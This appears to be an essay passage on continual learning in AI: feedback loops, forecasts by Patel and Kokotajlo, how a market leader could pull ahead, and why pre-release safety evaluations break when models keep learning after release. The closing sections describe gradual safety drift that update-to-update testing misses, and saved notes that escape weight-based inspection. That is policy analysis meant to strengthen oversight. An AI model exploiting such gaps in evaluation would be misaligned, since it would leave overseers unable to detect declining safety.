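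80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* tests the software loop by whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. It reports that estimates from past research are inconclusive, but that there is a good chance it does. The deployment loop does worse on the equivalent test, because doubling the number of sessions increases the number of known situations by only 41% if s = 2, and by less than 100% for any s above 1. The deployment loop can explode only if customers increase their use of the model faster than its capability improves, or if lessons make later learning easier.

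People who expect automated research to come first see deployment as a later stage. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describes a sequence in which scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research, software then improves explosively inside data centres, and AI finally becomes expert in thousands of fields by learning from each field's data. In 2025, Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated researchers to speed up its invention.

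Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that AI companies are paying for training in web browsing and spreadsheets, which they wouldn't need if they expected automated researchers to solve learning soon. Kokotajlo replies that the automated researchers only have to speed up ordinary research, perhaps doing five to fifteen years of work in one to three. Reed objects that researchers confined to a data centre would have trouble telling which learning method works best without a varied supply of real problems, and this objection seems harder to answer. Automated research might still invent the method, which deployed copies would then use to learn from their work.

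### Whether the leader pulls away

Patel has also changed position on competition. In December 2025, he pointed out that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition between AI companies. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* instead forecast that the rewards for being ahead would grow. The best model would get the hardest work and the most useful feedback, and so improve further. Companies would also release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Patel thinks that with continual learning, such a delay would give up four months of experience to rivals.

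In the feedback model, whether a leader's relative advantage grows or shrinks depends on gr − b. Suppose two companies start with capabilities of 4 and 1, and each company's deployment depends only on its own model. In the quadratic case, they reach 49 and 36 after ten years. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.4, although the gap widens from 3 to 13. With exponential growth the ratio would stay at 4, and with explosive growth it would rise.

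But customers compare models, so a leader can take sessions from its rivals. Suppose the leader has had 900,000 sessions and a rival 100,000, with s = 2. The rival's model has learned from a third as many situations, but only 0.22% of its sessions bring something unfamiliar, against 0.07% of the leader's. Few customers would notice the difference in a short task. In a job with 1,000 situations, the leader's copy would have a 48% chance of meeting nothing unfamiliar, and the rival's would have an 11% chance. Pooled experience should therefore give a leader its largest advantage in long, unsupervised work.

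Rivals have ways to catch up without gathering the same experience. Patel suggests that rumours, reverse engineering and hiring each other's staff may have kept companies close so far. The Dwarkesh Podcast reader who expects long tails adds that past progress came largely from data available to everyone, and that this may change once AI can do the work of an average AI researcher.

The cost of running separate weights also favours large organisations. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once with the same weights. A company with thousands of busy agents could run its own version efficiently, but one person with a private version might need more than 100 times as much computing for the same answer. If personal learning required changing all the weights, small customers would have to share a model,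 and its vendor would keep control of what it learned.

### Rules written for a model that stays the same

A model that keeps learning after release doesn't fit rules that require testing between training and release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights are no longer the ones that evaluators tested. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk at a research conference, adds that many methods for aligning models with human intentions also assume a single, unchanging base model.

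Patel concludes that governments shouldn't settle on a system of safety rules yet. If they want to inspect AI companies, he thinks monthly or quarterly visits would make more sense than a single check before release. A company that updated its model every five hours, as happens with Composer, would release about 146 versions between monthly inspections and 438 between quarterly ones, so automatic tests would need to supplement the inspections.

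A developer that updates its model often can still test each version before release, as Cursor does with Composer. A five-hour cycle is too short for outside experts to spend weeks testing every version, but a rule could require quick tests of each update and periodic full evaluations.

A company that compares each version of a model only with the one before may never notice a gradual decline in safety. If every update makes the model 0.1% worse at refusing dangerous requests, too little for a quick test to detect, the model will have lost about 14% of that ability after 146 updates. The company would do better to compare each version with the last one that experts fully evaluated, and to keep that version ready in case it has to go back.

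Rules that cover only changes to the weights would also miss many of the changes that come from saved notes. Tablan and colleagues' banking agent improved greatly by saving notes, with no change to its weights. A shared note could likewise make an AI bookkeeper less safe, so an inspector should test it with the notes that customers' copies read.
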